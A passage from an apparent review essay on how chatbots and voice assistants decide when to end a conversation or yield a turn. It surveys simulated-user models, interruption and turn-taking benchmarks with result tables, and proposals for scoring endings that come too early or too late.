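The sales study counts only the company's benefits and costs. The customer's time is left out, and a contract the customer later regrets is worth as much as one they needed. A company could design a chatbot's stopping rule around its own interests in the same way. If each extra minute of conversation counts as a gain, $w_t$ is positive and the rule may never end a conversation. If only the cost of computing counts, the rule ends every conversation at once.

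The company can also accept losing some sales, because its salespeople use the saved time to find other customers. A person whose chatbot stops before giving an important safety warning doesn't benefit from time saved for someone else. A stopping rule for chatbots would therefore need to penalize stopping too early much more heavily than the sales model does.

The training method doesn't transfer directly either. It works because the sales model is silent, so the recording shows what would have happened if the model had waited. A chatbot writes half of the conversation. Its logs show what a user would have missed if the chatbot had stopped earlier, but not how the user would have replied if the chatbot had left out a closing offer or continued past the recorded end. The logs also rarely show whether the user benefited, whereas a sale is easy to record. Finding out what would have happened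 requires experiments with real people or a model that can simulate them.

### Simulated users who can leave

Researchers often test assistants by having another chatbot play the user, but chatbots do this badly because they rarely end a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to play the user, using 343,951 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Ensign and colleagues replayed. The models learned to write each user message from a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, the correct output was a special token that ends the conversation, so the models learned when users leave in the same way that a chatbot learns when to end a reply.

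The team tested these models on PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations, by checking whether each model produced the token where the real user had stopped. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of predicted endings that were real) with recall (the share of real endings that the model predicted). Of the two trained models, the one with 8 billion parameters scored 63.5 out of 100 and the one with 1 billion scored 56.8. GPT-4o-mini scored 15.3 and GPT-4o scored 1.4, although both were instructed to end the conversation once the user's goal was met. GPT-4o-mini was usually right when it ended a conversation, but it seldom did so.

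The comparison with GPT-4o makes a score of 63.5 look more impressive than it is. If conversations averaged four exchanges, a program that predicted an ending after every reply would have a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 40. The real endings are also an imperfect standard, because they show when people left, not when they should have. People may have left because they got the answer, gave up or had something else to do.

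A developer could use such a model to test whether an assistant's closing offers prolong conversations. The same simulated users would talk to two versions of the assistant, one with closing offers and one without, and the developer would count the exchanges after each user had reached their goal. Naous and colleagues didn't try this, and they blocked the ending token when their model talked to an assistant.

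Simulated users can also leave too soon. In *CustomerSim* (2026), a Qwen model simulating shoppers wrongly ended 26.78% of conversations on its first turn, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. A developer who relied on the Qwen shoppers could not see how the assistant would have ended those conversations.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven assistants with simulated users who decided after each reply whether to continue the conversation. Its 1,000 test cases came from the logs of a Chinese chatbot. The benchmark distinguished satisfied exits from abandoned conversations. It also directly measured how often assistants closed with an offer to continue, which YapBench and DarkBench don't. Claude Opus 4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with a routine offer of this kind, while the other six assistants ranged from 21.4% to 35.2%.

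Assistants that made more closing offers had more conversations that ended early, with a correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the most satisfied exits (152) and the most abandonments (47). The simulated user may take an offer as a sign that the answer is complete, and so leave. Hong and colleagues warn that the pattern may come from the way their simulator ends conversations. The correlation is also based on only seven assistants, and one that makes nearly twice as many offers as any other can largely determine it. The result doesn't show that closing offers make real people leave sooner.

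Evaluations should distinguish users who leave because their problem is solved from users who leave because the assistant isn't helping. *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, counts a simulated user's early exit as a failure by the chatbot, since most of these users left because the support wasn't helping. On factual questions, the same rule would penalise an assistant for solving the problem in one reply.

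### Giving up the turn in speech

A voice assistant also has to decide when to stop talking, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to annoy a person the assistant is interrupting. Full-duplex models can listen while they speak, so they can in principle stop mid-word.

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten speech systems by interrupting them. A simulated user broke in with a recorded remark, such as a new question, and the system passed if it ended its turn. The yield latency is the time from the start of the interruption to the end of that turn. A follow-up measure checked whether the system then stayed quiet until the user finished, except for brief sounds of acknowledgement and some overlap in the final second.

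| System | Stopped | Yield latency (seconds) | Stayed quiet afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 0.96 | 70.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 | 100% |
| Freeze-Omni | 94.7% | 1.80 | 100% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.41 | 98.3% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 98.8% | 3.05 | 93.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 98.2% | 3.47 | 98.8% |
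| FLM-Audio | 97.3% | 4.13 | 100% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 95.1% | 5.20 | 93.1% |

The pass rates are high partly because the test has no deadline, so a system that ignores the user, finishes what it was saying and then goes quiet also passes. The follow-up measure excludes such a case if the system finishes only after the user has stopped speaking. The latencies are more informative. At 150 words a minute, Raon-SpeechChat would say about 13 more words after the user broke in, compared with about four for GPT-Realtime-2.1. Moshi stopped fastest but often started again before the user had finished.

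The systems did far worse when the user wanted them to wrap up than when the user interrupted to stop them. In one condition, the user said something like "Yeah, yeah" during a detailed explanation to show that they had understood. The system was meant to keep talking but wrap up quickly. On average, the systems kept talking in 85.4% of cases, but shortened their explanation in only 4.5% of those. The hint is subtle, though human reviewers agreed with its label in 11 of the 13 cases they checked.

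In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) compared what speech systems did with what people had done at the same moments in real conversations. In 176 unscripted chats, they identified 427 pauses where the listener stayed silent and the speaker went on, and 482 points where the listener replied. They tested the systems on a random 300 of each. The median pause was just under a second.

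| System | Stayed silent at pauses | Length of reply in seconds, relative to the person's | Length in words, relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 0% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT Realtime (default setting) | 2% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Moshi | 39% | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 7.8 | 3.9 |

The low figures for silence result mostly from settings. For Grok, Gemini and GPT Realtime, separate software detected a short silence and requested a reply, so the model could not decide whether the speaker had finished. Grok spoke during only 7% of the pauses because it was slow, and in 86% of cases its words arrived after the speaker had resumed. With a detector that also considers the meaning of the words, GPT Realtime stayed silent at 5% of a smaller set of pauses. Moshi and PersonaPlex, which decide for themselves whether to speak, were the only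 systems that often stayed silent.

They may also be the worst at finishing, since both were still producing speech at the 30-second cap in at least 90% of their replies. However, Bastani and Modarressi found that faults in their test software could make a reply look longer than it was, so these two durations are unreliable. The evidence that GPT Realtime and Gemini gave longer replies is stronger, because few of GPT Realtime's replies and about a quarter of Gemini's reached the cap. It is less clear that these replies were too long, because they were compared with those of a person in a lively, casual chat, and someone who asks a voice assistant for directions may need a longer answer than a friend would give.

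### What a test of ending at the right turn would need

No published text benchmark appears to measure both how often an assistant ends a conversation too early and how often it ends one too late. Some cover part of the problem. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests how a model responds when the user signals that a topic is finished ("got it") or withdraws a request ("never mind"). A judge model classifies the reply. After "got it", "Glad to help clarify!" passes and another explanation of the same point fails. The benchmark has 20 examples of each signal in each of its three sets. It does not test whether the model could have stopped before the user gave the signal.

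*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measures the opposite error, stopping too early. Its models have to ask for missing facts before they answer, and they stopped asking too early more often when more facts were missing. When the researchers blocked any answer until the model had asked a minimum number of questions, the models asked more than the minimum. The standard version of the test doesn't tell models how many turns they have, because knowing this can change when they stop. A benchmark for endings should likewise not tell models that it scores endings.

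Annotators could label the end point of each conversation by reading it one turn at a time, without seeing what came next, and marking where the user had what they came for. Where they disagreed, the label could be a range of turns. Written criteria would help, such as those in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that has its simulated callers hang up once the agent has resolved the request, transferred the call or made no progress for five turns. The criteria also have to separate necessary questions from unnecessary ones. A rule in *Testing the Testers* (2025) fails a call if the assistant's last message invites a reply that never comes. This would catch a needless closing offer, but it would also fail an assistant that asked a necessary question, such as a child's weight, and got no answer.

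**Penalties for both errors.** Suppose 50 of 100 conversations are complete and the other 50 need one more question. An assistant that always stops and one that always continues each make 50 errors. If the penalty is five points for stopping too early and one point for continuing too long, their totals are 250 and 50. The ranking depends on these weights, which should be higher for a medical question than for a film recommendation. Benchmark results should therefore include both error rates as well as any combined score.

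After saying thank you, some users leave and others think of another question. The assistant sees the same text in both cases when it replies, so it would be unfair to mark the same reply right in one and wrong in the other. The benchmark could include both versions of each conversation and average the scores, weighted by how often real users come back. It should also test whether the assistant answers in full, without repeating its goodbye, when a user says goodbye and then writes "actually, what about the deposit?"
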